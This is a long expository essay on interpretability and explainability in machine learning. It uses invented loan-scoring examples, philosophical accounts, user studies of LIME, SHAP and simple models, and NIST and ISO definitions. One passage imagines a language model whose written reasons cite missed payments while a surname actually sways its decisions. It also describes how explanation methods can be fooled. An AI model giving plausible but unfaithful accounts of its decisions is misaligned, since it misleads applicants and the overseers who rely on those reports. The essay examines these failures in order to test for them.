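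The law's false assumptions are idealizations, meaning deliberate misrepresentations that help people understand something. Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME's misrepresentations. They make the model simple enough to use, since an applicant can think about three weighted features but not 12,301 weights and constants. They can also show what doesn't matter. A physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero signals that it makes hardly any difference in a thin gas, and LIME likewise gives no weight to features it leaves out.

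Idealizations can also focus attention on one causal pattern by leaving out others that matter. Fleisher takes an example from Potochnik about vampire bats, which sometimes feed regurgitated blood to bats that failed to find a meal. Biologists explain this with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, and the facts they replace affect how behaviour evolves. Setting those facts aside makes it easier to see that sharing with bats that share in return benefits a bat in the long run. LIME similarly concentrates on small changes to an application, which are usually the ones an applicant can make.

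Fleisher treats these benefits as fallible evidence that a misrepresentation is a good one. Anybody can invent a simple, false model, so a surrogate must also fit the network's behaviour and predict it well. He admits that different methods often appear to give conflicting explanations, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He therefore shows that a surrogate can provide understanding, but not that any particular LIME report does.

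Flagging and focusing are also in tension. Scientists know that a zero in the gas law stands for something that makes almost no difference, and that the facts omitted from the bat model make a real difference. But an applicant whose report omits their years at their current address can't tell whether the network didn't use that information or LIME left it out to keep the list short.

### Sullivan's rules for a good distortion

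Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem, but thinks Fleisher has only shown what LIME is meant to do. Her example of a failed idealization is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the country's health institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This assumption put too much blame on farms, and the institute dropped it from the model.

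Sullivan separates good distortions from deceptive ones using Strevens's idea that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law passes this test in the right conditions. Physicists can add increasingly detailed terms for the interactions between molecules and see that they hardly change the pressure of a thin gas. The 5-kilometre limit fails the test because it changed how much of the pollution the model attributed to roads.

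She then turns this idea into rules that researchers could test. Let $b$ be the black box and $e$ the surrogate:

- **Map.** The surrogate gives the same output as the black box for every input, so $b(x) = e(x)$ for all $x$.
- **Elimination.** Let $X$ be all the features of an application and $I_e$ those that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any set $Y$ of these irrelevant features leaves the black box's decision unchanged, so $b(X - Y) = b(X)$.
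- **Prob.** One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold $t$.

LIME fails the map rule because it doesn't match every output. Sullivan thinks even a probability of 0.8 may be too low to support a causal claim, because applicants may want the actual reason for their refusal rather than the most probable one. A probable reason may be enough for a developer looking for faults. Matching outputs also doesn't show that the surrogate relies on the right features, so Sullivan suggests that a method may have to satisfy both map and elimination. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination.

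Elimination is hard to test. System B needs all 20 figures, so the developer can't remove one and has to replace it with another value. Replacing the applicant's three years in the job with the average of six years might not change the refusal, but replacing them with 20 years might reverse it. The rule needs to specify which replacements count.

Her framework also requires that a distortion serve the purpose of the explanation and that users know its limits. The gas law works well partly because its users generally know enough physics to see where it idealizes. Few applicants know the limits of LIME, so a LIME explanation that would be a harmless simplification for the developer may mislead an applicant.

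### Ninety-five matches and the wrong reason

An invented case shows how far apart map and elimination can be. A network decides on 100 similar applications that differ only in income and postcode. It approves everyone who earns 45,000 or more and ignores postcodes. A consultant has to explain its decisions, but the lender withholds the incomes for privacy. So the consultant builds a surrogate that approves applicants from the north of the city and refuses those from the south. People in the north usually earn more, so the surrogate does well:

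| | Earns 45,000 or more (network approves) | Earns less (network refuses) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north (surrogate approves) | 48 | 3 |
| Lives in the south (surrogate refuses) | 2 | 47 |

The surrogate agrees with the network on 48 + 47 = 95 of the 100 applications, so it would pass a probabilistic version of the map rule with a threshold of 0.9. But the network's outputs would not change if the lender swapped every applicant's postcode. If the lender raised the incomes of the 50 refused applicants to 50,000, all 50 would get their loans. The surrogate treats income as irrelevant, so it fails elimination badly.

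Higher fidelity would not have revealed the mistake. Without the five exceptions, the surrogate would have matched the network on every file, so comparing their outputs on those files would have shown no difference. To find the mistake, the consultant would have had to alter some applications and rerun them.

An applicant who relies on the mistaken explanation might move house for nothing, or accuse the lender of discriminating against the south when the network doesn't use postcodes. The reverse mistake would be worse, because a surrogate based on income could hide a network's use of postcodes.

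Fleisher can accept all this, because he requires an explanation to contain information about causal patterns. Income, not postcode, causes the network's output in Woodward's sense, so the surrogate doesn't explain the refusals. So a high fidelity score isn't enough to show that a surrogate resembles the gas law, and someone also has to check that changing the listed features changes the output.

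LIME would probably avoid this mistake if it had the incomes, because it generates variants of an application by drawing each feature separately, which breaks the link between postcode and income. But this can also produce an application from a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in one job, and the network's output for such an application may reveal little about its output for real applicants.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without replicating a black box's exact reasoning, because it can still improve people's functional understanding of the system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The postcode surrogate offers some of these benefits. By learning it, a loan officer could predict 95 of the 100 outputs and notice if the network suddenly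 behaved differently. But she couldn't use it to tell applicants how to get a loan, and if she cited an applicant's postcode to justify a refusal, she would be giving a reason the network ignored. Claims about functional understanding should therefore specify whether people can only predict outputs or can also change them.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations in science, provided researchers state their limits and test them. Oh calls this bounded factivity, meaning truth within openly acknowledged limits. By this standard, the consultant may say that postcode predicts the network's decision in 95 of these 100 files, but not that the network refused anyone because of their postcode.

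Oh also compares post hoc explanations to those of human experts, who often make good decisions but reconstruct their reasons afterwards. People accept expert judgement because it is reliable, so perhaps they should accept AI systems on similar terms. This is a better reason to rely on the decisions than to believe the explanations. If a loan officer is usually right but invents her reasons, the lender can trust her recommendations, but the applicant doesn't learn why she recommended a refusal.

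### Accurate statements that mislead

System B's network itself returns the 0.55 for one missed payment, so no surrogate can distort it. Sullivan argues that such explanations still involve idealization, because someone has to choose which of the many possible changes to report.

Suppose System B also returns 0.57 when the officer changes the applicant's years at their current address from one to ten. If the lender mentions only the missed payment, everything in its letter is true, but the applicant doesn't learn that the network also responds to how long they have lived there. Sullivan calls exploiting the flexibility of these methods to show people only agreeable explanations "explanation hacking". Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, adds that explanations can deceive without bad intentions, because of a method's limits, human biases or an organisation's priorities. The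 officer might leave out the address because her form has room for only one reason.

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that explanations that follow the field's best practice can still deceive people, because people trust explanations too readily and rely too much on systems that seem transparent. They demonstrated the problem in a user study. A lender therefore can't show that its explanations are accurate by showing that customers like them.

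A statement can also be true of the network but false of borrowers. Sullivan distinguishes how an explanation represents a model from how the model represents the world. "More years in your job would raise your estimate" may correctly describe System B, even if staying in a job longer doesn't help people repay. An applicant who wants a loan mainly needs to know about the network, but the head of lending, who decides whether to keep using it, also needs to know about borrowers.

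### How often explanation methods disagree or fail

Disagreement between explanation methods was an early sign of trouble. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, combined interviews with data scientists and an analysis of how often explanations disagree in practice. Of the people interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. For example, LIME and a second method might both rank missed payments as the top feature for a refusal, but LIME might rank income and years in the job next, while the second method ranks years at the address and number of loans.

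Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In the postcode case, the network approved 48 of 51 northern applicants (94%) and 2 of 49 southern ones (4%). A method that compares the outputs for people in the two areas would give postcode a large weight, while a method that changes only the postcode would give it none. Both results are correct, but a developer who sees only the two lists cannot tell why they differ. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) repeats the concern that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

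That paper proposes training models partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. It treats explanations as one signal among several checks and takes no position on their true value. This caution is sensible, since two methods can agree because they share a fault. A network whose explanations agree is more convenient to work with, but calling it more explainable would require separate evidence that the explanations are accurate.

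Several popular methods have done poorly in direct tests of accuracy. Sullivan reports a 2019 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. Oh cites a 2024 study by Bilodeau and colleagues, which found that many popular post hoc methods did no better than random attribution. If one of System B's 20 features decided a refusal, a random list of three features would include it 15% of the time.

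People can also deceive these methods deliberately. Sullivan reports that Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that they could hide the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, another popular method that gives each feature a share of the output. A dishonest lender could try something similar by adding a program that checks whether a file looks real. The lender could then judge real applicants by their address and made-up ones by their income. Because LIME learns from made-up files, it would tend to report income rather than address.

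Oh notes that Bilodeau and colleagues also found that carefully designed methods for specific tasks could be reliable, so these results don't apply to every post hoc explanation. But they mean that installing LIME isn't enough to make System B explainable, even on Fleisher's definition, because LIME's reports may not contain the causal information he requires.

The lender can check this on its own network. Suppose it takes 200 refused applications, changes the feature that LIME ranks first in each, and finds that System B's estimate moves as the report implies in 150 of them. It could then say that LIME correctly identifies a feature that matters in about 75% of refusals. This claim is narrower than "our system is explainable", but the auditor can repeat the test.

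### When a model writes its own reasons

Large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text, can write explanations of their own outputs, which Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanations. Results for LIME and SHAP don't show how accurate self-explanations are, because a language model produces them differently. Self-explanations also come without a measure of fit like LIME's $R^2$.

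Suppose the lender replaces System B with a language model that reads the credit file and writes a decision with reasons. Its answers vary, so the developer runs the original file and two altered versions 50 times each. With the original file, the model refuses the applicant in 40 runs, citing two missed payments. It refuses in 39 runs when the file shows only one missed payment, and in 20 when the payments are unchanged but the surname is different. The stated reason is clear and plausible, but changing the surname affected the decisions far more than removing a missed payment did.

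When a model writes its reasons before its decision, it takes them into account as it continues, so they can influence the decision, whereas a LIME report comes too late to do so. The developer can test for this influence by deleting the sentence about missed payments and letting the model continue from there. If the decision changes, the sentence played a part in it. But the surname may still have influenced which reasons the model wrote, and a reader couldn't tell that from the text.

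Erasmus and colleagues would still call this model explainable, because its weights and input explain its output. Fleisher and the requirements engineers would first need evidence that the letters give applicants true information about what produced the decision. Without that evidence, the lender can say that the model provides reasons, but not that those reasons make the model explainable to the applicant.

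## Whether stakeholders understand the models called interpretable

A developer can check an explanation's accuracy by comparing it with the model, but has to test people to find out whether they understand it. Under Fleisher's definition, a model is interpretable for someone who can understand it well enough, so anyone who calls System A interpretable for loan officers is predicting that they can. If the lender gives the scorecard to 20 loan officers and most can't work out who gets a loan, the prediction is false, even if the formula is short.

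Researchers have often called models interpretable without checking whether people understand them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim criticized the usual evaluations for relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Neither approach shows which of two "interpretable" models people understand better. For example, a scorecard with five features and a program that compares each applicant with five typical borrowers are both small, but counting their parts doesn't show which a loan officer would find easier to follow.

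### Three levels of testing

By interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim mean the ability to explain something to people, or show it to them, in a way they can understand. They sort tests of it into three levels:

- **Application-grounded tests** involve the intended users and their real work. Loan officers might handle real applications with and without LIME reports while the lender counts how many faulty refusals they catch. The test should also measure how much an explanation from an experienced colleague helps, for comparison.
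- **Human-grounded tests** involve people doing a simplified task. Laypeople can take part, so these tests are cheaper and can be larger.
- **Functionally-grounded tests** involve no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list.

For the second level, they suggest asking people to choose the better of two explanations, to work out a model's output from an explanation and an input, or to say what would have to change to get a different output. On the scorecard, the second task might be to decide whether the lender approves someone with an income of 60,000, one missed payment and a new job (12 − 3 + 0 = 9, so it does). Researchers can then measure Lipton's simulatability by recording how many people get the answer right and how long they take, instead of judging from the formula whether a person could do it.

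A functionally-grounded test uses a proxy for human understanding, so its value depends on the evidence that the proxy matches what people understand. The CORELS program penalises every extra rule, which makes its lists more interpretable only if people understand shorter lists better. The complexity classes of Barceló and colleagues are also functionally-grounded measures, since they describe how much computation is needed.

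Doshi-Velez and Kim propose collecting results in a large table, with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a score in each cell for how well people did. Patterns in the table could show which tasks need similar explanations. They suspect that the explanation people need depends on how much time they have, how experienced they are, and whether they want to know about one decision or general patterns. They acknowledge that the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

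### How much does the information help?

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, express the benefit of an explanation as a number. They call whoever receives the information the target model, $M_T$, which can be a person or a program. Let $e_{M_T}$ be the target's expected error on some task beforehand, and $e_{M_T(I)}$ its expected error after it receives the information $I$. The procedure that supplies the information is δ-interpretable for this target if

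$$e_{M_T(I)} \le \delta \cdot e_{M_T}$$

A smaller δ is better. At 0.5, the error at least halves, and at 1, it doesn't grow. A procedure that meets the condition at 0.5 also meets it at 0.8, so the smallest δ that works is the informative one.

Suppose the lender gives two loan officers the same one-page summary of how System B treats each feature. Each officer predicts the network's decisions on 100 applications before reading the summary and on 100 new ones afterward.

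| | Wrong before | Wrong after | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced officer | 20 | 15 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| New officer | 40 | 20 | 20/40 = 0.5 |

By δ, the page is more interpretable for the new officer because she learned more from it, but she still makes more mistakes than her colleague. δ measures how much someone gains from information, while Fleisher's definition concerns how well they understand the model afterwards. If the lender considers 15 mistakes in 100 acceptable, System B passes for the experienced officer and fails for the new one, although the new officer has the better δ.

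The ratio behaves oddly for people who already do well, because two officers who learn nothing can get opposite scores. An officer who makes one mistake before seeing the page and one after gets a δ of 1, which suggests that the page was useless. For an officer who makes no mistakes either time, the condition becomes $0 \le \delta \cdot 0$, which holds even when δ is 0, the best possible value.

The definition uses expected errors, which the lender has to estimate from samples. With 100 applications each time, the difference between two counts like the experienced officer's typically varies by about five through luck, so her improvement may not be real. The new officer's improvement is probably too large to be due to luck, but she may have improved through practice. To check for that, the lender would also need to test some officers twice without giving them the page.

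Dhurandhar and colleagues report one case with a human target. They showed an engineer at a semiconductor plant a short rule list built from data on 8,926 wafers. The list helped him find and fix a problem with gas flows, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. The error fell from 20% to 19%, so δ was 0.95. The improvement was small, but they say that even small increases in yield save the industry billions of dollars, so how good a value of δ is depends on the task.

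In another of their examples, the target is a linear model that predicts people's medical costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. Its average error was 103.64% of mean spending. Adding 19 variables from a more detailed model with 264 categories reduced this to 95.83%, a δ of about 0.925. The target has to remain the same kind of model, so it can only use information that fits its form. System A could use the information that a missed payment should deduct 4 points instead of 3, but not that missed payments matter less for high earners, because a weighted sum deducts the same number of points per missed payment for everyone.

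*TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper on the same definition, explains why something can be called interpretable to a scorecard, which may seem strange. It argues that an observer who can't talk to the target can only tell that information got through by seeing the target's performance change. It compares the procedure to a teacher and the target to a student whose parent checks the student's results before and after a lesson. If the results get worse, δ is above 1 and the teacher was "interpretable but bad". In experiments on handwritten digits, the most complex source model didn't necessarily help a simple target most.

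This reply makes the choice of task very important. If the task is to predict which applicants will repay, an officer can improve by copying System B's estimates without understanding them. The lender can avoid this by asking her to predict the network's output on files she hasn't seen. Tomsett and colleagues say their definition is compatible with δ-interpretability, but they require the person to gain information from an explanation as well as use it, which rules out mere copying.

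### Six abilities and how to test them

Speith and colleagues propose six clusters of abilities instead of one task. The table applies their proposal to the invented lender:

| Ability | What the person can do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what an output stands for | Is 0.38 the chance of repaying or of defaulting? |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output or its basis is adequate | Is anything wrong with a refusal based on the application's reference number? |
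| Predicting | Anticipate the output | Will this new applicant get a loan? |
| Intervening | Find a change that produces a chosen result | What would bring this score up to 8? |
| Explaining | Describe causes or how the parts work together | Why did this applicant score 5? |
| Designing | Specify the parts and how they fit together | Draw up a scorecard that meets the lender's rules |

The abilities further down the table tend to be harder, though intervening and explaining are on the same level. The order doesn't always hold. For example, an officer who knows little about lending might explain a refusal correctly but be unable to judge whether it was reasonable.

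Predicting and intervening can also come apart, as in the postcode case, because intervening usually requires people to know which inputs make a difference.

Researchers have already tested most of these abilities. Speith and colleagues point out that the developers of LIME tested assessing by asking people to choose between equally accurate models that relied on different strategies, and tested intervening by asking people to improve a model after seeing explanations. Nobody seems to have tested designing in an experiment. Designing means specifying how the system works, and training a deep network doesn't demonstrate that ability, so the developer of System B hasn't shown it even though she built the network.

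One objection is that someone might have an ability without understanding. A loan officer could recite an explanation she doesn't grasp, or guess correctly. Speith and colleagues answer that reciting doesn't count as explaining, nor guessing as predicting, and that researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or predict several altered cases. Krishnan objects instead that abilities result from interpretability and don't constitute it. A person might understand a model but be unable to put it into words. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but think they capture enough to be useful. Their answer is convincing for the lender's purposes, because an officer who understands a refusal but can't explain it doesn't help the applicant.

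They reject self-reports as a measure of understanding because people can think they understand an explanation when they don't. This is especially important when the writer of the explanation benefits from misleading the reader. Suppose a lender tests two letters explaining its decisions, each on 100 applicants. With letter A, 90 say they understand, but only 30 can tell which altered applications would succeed. With letter B, 60 say they understand and 80 can tell. If the lender relied on self-reports, it would choose letter A, and 50 more applicants in every hundred would be unable to tell which changes would help them.

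### Can people use a formula they can see?

The largest of these experiments, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), tested predicting and assessing separately. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they argue that researchers can't manipulate or measure interpretability directly, and can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of features, and measure what people then do. They write that whether a model is interpretable "should be defined by user behavior".

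The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. These four groups saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

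After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, and the difference from the other groups was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). This supports the common belief that people can follow small, visible formulas.

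On typical apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted the model's predictions. But those who saw the two-feature formula followed the predictions no more closely than those who saw eight features and no weights (p = 0.5).

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 and made its prediction much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake *less* than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). Another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a real sale price. People without any model came closest to that price on average, and people who could see the weights made larger errors than people whose model had hidden weights.

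A scorecard could cause the same kind of mistake. An applicant with an income of 40,000, eight missed payments and 30 years in the same job scores 8 − 24 + 30 = 14 on System A, so the lender approves the loan. An officer who has done the sum correctly may accept the answer without asking whether anyone should lend to a person with eight missed payments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices ten times lower, in case New York's prices had confused the participants, and got much the same results. They suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that certain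 apartments were unusual. Showing people the weights again made a difference when there was no note, but essentially none when there was.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. This measure can distinguish people who moved towards the model from people who agreed with it from the start. It also showed no meaningful difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

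The people who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model's output, behind even those who saw no weights. Their price estimates were also the least accurate. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments. Most people would call a linear model with eight features interpretable, and eight is only slightly more than the seven or so things Rudin thinks people can keep in mind at once.

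These experiments show why "understands the model" is too coarse a description. Seeing the two-feature formula made people better at predicting the model's output, but seeing a formula made them worse at assessing an unusual prediction unless something drew their attention to it. A lender that wants its officers to catch mistakes can't assume that a scorecard they can calculate by hand will help. The lender may need a separate warning for unusual files.

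### Do models of the "interpretable" kind have an advantage?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compares models that researchers usually call interpretable with black boxes. It uses "interpretable", as Rudin does, for certain types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. It defines "explainability", adapting Miller, as how well someone can predict and understand a model's output. With these definitions, an experiment can test whether interpretable models are more explainable.

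They ran two online surveys with 168 participants each. In one, people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year, so that the school could offer tutoring. In the other, people from the property rental business used models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which houses to inspect.

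Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear model, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Everyone saw a list of the features that mattered most to the model overall, and some participants also saw a SHAP diagram, which shows how much each feature contributed to one output.

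The first task was to predict the model's output for one student or house, and the second was to name the feature most important to the model overall. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task, though results differed between particular models. People in the education survey predicted outputs best with the black box that had no SHAP diagram, while those in the housing survey did best with the black box that had one. On the second task, people did best with the linear model and the black box with SHAP.

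People did worst with the decision tree on the second task because many chose the feature at the top, which isn't necessarily the most important. Suppose a lender uses a tree that splits applicants first by home ownership and then, for both owners and renters, by missed payments. If the lender refuses almost everyone with two or more missed payments, those decide most cases, even though home ownership is at the top. So people who can follow a path through a tree can still misjudge which features matter most overall.

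Participants had a list of important features, which is already a global explanation, for both the black-box and the simple models. The experiment therefore tested whether a formula or a tree diagram adds anything to such a list. Its results don't show that people understand a black box as well as a simple model when they get no help with either.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two kinds of model are equally explainable. Each person did each task only once per model, which gave 160 answers for each kind of model in each survey. If about 70% of answers were right, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage of that size. Each survey also used only four student or house profiles, and the results might have differed with others. Bell and colleagues add that the second task confused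 some participants, who named the most important feature for the case they were shown instead of for the whole model. The scores on that task are therefore probably too low.

The experiment also bears on Rudin's claim that interpretable models needn't be less accurate. The best interpretable model and the best black box had almost the same overall accuracy in both surveys. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they need to know how accurate a model is for the quarter it ranks highest. For that quarter, the best black box was right 85% of the time and the best interpretable model 78%. The two were equal on this measure in the education survey, so a lender would have to test both kinds of model on its own data and decide which errors matter.

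Either the size of the models or the task could explain why these findings differ from those of the apartment experiments. A two-feature formula helped people there, while the student data had 33 features and the housing data 20. Participants in the apartment experiments also had to guess a price, while those in the surveys only had to choose between two answers, for which a list of important features may be enough. An experiment that varied the size of the models and kept the task the same could show whether size explains the difference.

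### When people feel that they understand

Explanations can change how people feel about a model without changing how well they use it. Bell and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised people's confidence but barely affected the quality of their decisions. They also describe a workplace where people preferred a system with explanations that made no sense to them over one with none. In another experiment, people judged the fairness of the same model differently depending on whether they saw a local or a global explanation.

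The apartment experiments found a weaker effect of this kind. In the first, people shown the two-feature formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model's predictions, on a five-point scale, than people given the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed those predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. A visible formula may therefore make people slightly more confident than their behaviour suggests, but the evidence is inconsistent.

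People can also underrate how well they can use a model. Participants in both of Bell and colleagues' surveys found the interpretable models more confusing than the black boxes, although their task results did not differ significantly between the two kinds. A lender that chose between models by asking its staff which was less confusing might reject a readable scorecard that the staff could use just as well. These results support Speith and colleagues' case against self-reports better than the well-known finding that people overestimate their understanding of everyday objects, because they concern AI models and show that feelings can mislead in either direction.

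### Does it depend on who the person is?

If interpretability is relative to a stakeholder, different people should get different results from the same model and the same information. The experiments on apartments and public policy didn't test this directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues assigned similar laypeople to different presentations, and Bell and colleagues gave their two professions different models. An average over everyone can hide the differences that the definition is about. In this invented example, 50 people with statistical training and 50 without predict a model's outputs, using either a formula or a list of important features:

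| | Right with the formula | Right with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 90% | 60% |
| Untrained | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone | 70% | 70% |

The lender should give the formula to its statisticians and the list to everyone else. A researcher who reported only the last row would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference which one people get.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 publications on user studies, cites a study that combined several methods and found that people with different backgrounds in AI perceived AI explanations differently. This supports the stakeholder-relative definition less directly than a test of abilities would, because how people perceive an explanation may differ from what they can do with it.

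The fourth apartment experiment better supports a related claim, that interpretability depends on more than the model. With the weights visible and the predictions the same, a short note about unusual apartments changed how well people corrected a mistake. A definition that mentions only the model's form can't explain this difference, but the requirements engineers' definition can, because it includes the information people get and the context in which they get it.

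The results count most clearly against the idea that a simple form is enough to make a model understandable, since people struggled with eight visible weights and misread decision trees. Rudin could reply that the two-feature formula did help, and that she has always asked for models to be small as well as readable. She could also say that these experiments measured first impressions. Participants in the surveys spent about nine or ten minutes on average, whereas a loan officer may use the same scorecard every day for years, and an auditor can study it for weeks. It's quite possible that people who struggle with eight weights on the first day would use them well after a month. Testing the same officers several times would show whether the advantage of a readable model grows with practice.

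Combining more studies won't easily settle such questions, because researchers measure different things. Zhang and colleagues found that user studies conceptualise explainability along five dimensions, and sorted the measures into six groups. They also cite reviews in which the measures range from trust and satisfaction to task performance. If SHAP diagrams increase trust in one experiment but don't help people predict outputs in another, the results are compatible, and neither shows whether an applicant could use such a diagram to get a loan.

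The experiments on apartments, students and houses also date from 2022 or earlier, and their participants saw formulas, diagrams and lists. A language model can instead write each applicant a fluent letter, which may be easier to read than a formula but still be false. The lender could test such letters with the same methods. Suppose it asks applicants which of ten altered applications would succeed, and they get four wrong on average before reading the letter and six wrong afterwards. Then δ is 6/4 = 1.5, which means the letter made their predictions worse, even if they all say they understood it.

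## How standards, laws and practitioners use the two words

A lender that tests its letters on applicants learns what they understand, but it may still disappoint an auditor or regulator who means something else by "explainable". This is because official documents use "interpretable" and "explainable" as inconsistently as researchers do. The newest international standard is the closest to one of the academic definitions, since it makes explainability depend on the audience. The main American framework uses the words in almost the opposite way from Rudin, and European law uses both without defining either.

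### Mechanisms and meanings

In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the *AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* for voluntary use. The framework defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". According to the framework, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

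In NIST's terms, a description of System B's two layers and their weights would count towards explainability. Interpretability concerns what its output of 0.38 means: the network's estimate is that 38 in 100 such applicants will repay, and the lender wants at least 50. Neither requires a simple model. Rudin would call System A, the scorecard, interpretable because people can follow its formula, but NIST's terms would make it explainable because the formula represents a mechanism. Rudin treats LIME's reports as explanations, but they fit NIST's idea of interpretability, since NIST suggests addressing risks to *interpretability* by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which is what LIME tries to do.

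"How" and "why" don't separate interpretability from explainability very well. An applicant who reads "The second missed payment brought the estimate below 0.5" learns both how and why they were refused. Two people sorting such sentences into "how" and "why" answers would probably produce different lists.

NIST says descriptions of how a system works should suit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. Its definitions of the two terms name only people who operate, oversee or use a system, which leaves out someone whose application was refused. NIST's definition of transparency fits that applicant better, because it covers information for people who interact with a system, even unknowingly.

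NIST is revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those topics have nothing to do with how the two terms are defined, so NIST may well keep both definitions.

### The psychology behind the American definitions

The framework refers readers to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report that NIST published two years earlier. The report bases the distinction between the two terms on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people form several mental representations of the same information at once. A verbatim representation keeps the detail, such as "0.38", while a gist keeps only a distinction that matters, such as "too risky". According to the theory, people prefer to decide using the least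 precise representation that still separates their options.

For Broniatowski, an interpretation is a gist that connects an output to a person's goals and background knowledge. An explanation describes the process that produced the output. It is closer to a verbatim record than an interpretation is, though it need not be one. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that its computer detected an irregular flow of fuel. The driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic.

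Finding the right gist can take expertise. Broniatowski imagines several programs that detect malicious behaviour online, one of which is right 52.4% of the time and another only 26.7%. A novice would prefer the first. A computer scientist who knows that the two classes are equally common would see that the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that the second would be right 73.3% of the time if someone reversed all its answers.

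How detailed a gist people need depends on what they want to do. A loan officer who only has to apply the lender's rule can treat 0.38 and 0.49 alike, since both are below 0.5. An applicant with 0.49 would want to know that they only just missed the cutoff, because a small change might be enough next time.

Broniatowski tells designers to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?", a position close to Fleisher's. His claim that some people are better than others at deriving a meaningful interpretation from a precise explanation also resembles the view of Erasmus and colleagues. But he holds that people form explanations and interpretations in parallel, so an interpretation doesn't have to start from an explanation. He calls the direct evidence for separating the two in this way preliminary.

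Broniatowski's own example shows how hard it is to keep explanation and interpretation separate. A program rejects a rental applicant. The explanation gives the model's coefficients and shows that the result falls below a threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and could fix this by building one. Yet Broniatowski also imagines a person citing the lack of rental history as the reason for the same rejection, and he calls that a causal explanation.

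A gist can also be correct without revealing a fault in the model. "The network rated this applicant too risky" correctly states what 0.38 means, even if the network relied on the application's reference number. A lender could therefore make its outputs interpretable in this sense without learning what determines them.

### From "humans" to "a given human audience"

Two joint standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover this vocabulary. One of them, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), discusses explainability and transparency under separate headings as aspects of trustworthiness, but has no such heading for interpretability. It defines explainability as a system's property of expressing the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand.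 The definition doesn't specify which humans, so a LIME report on System B could arguably meet it if the developer understood the report but no applicant did.

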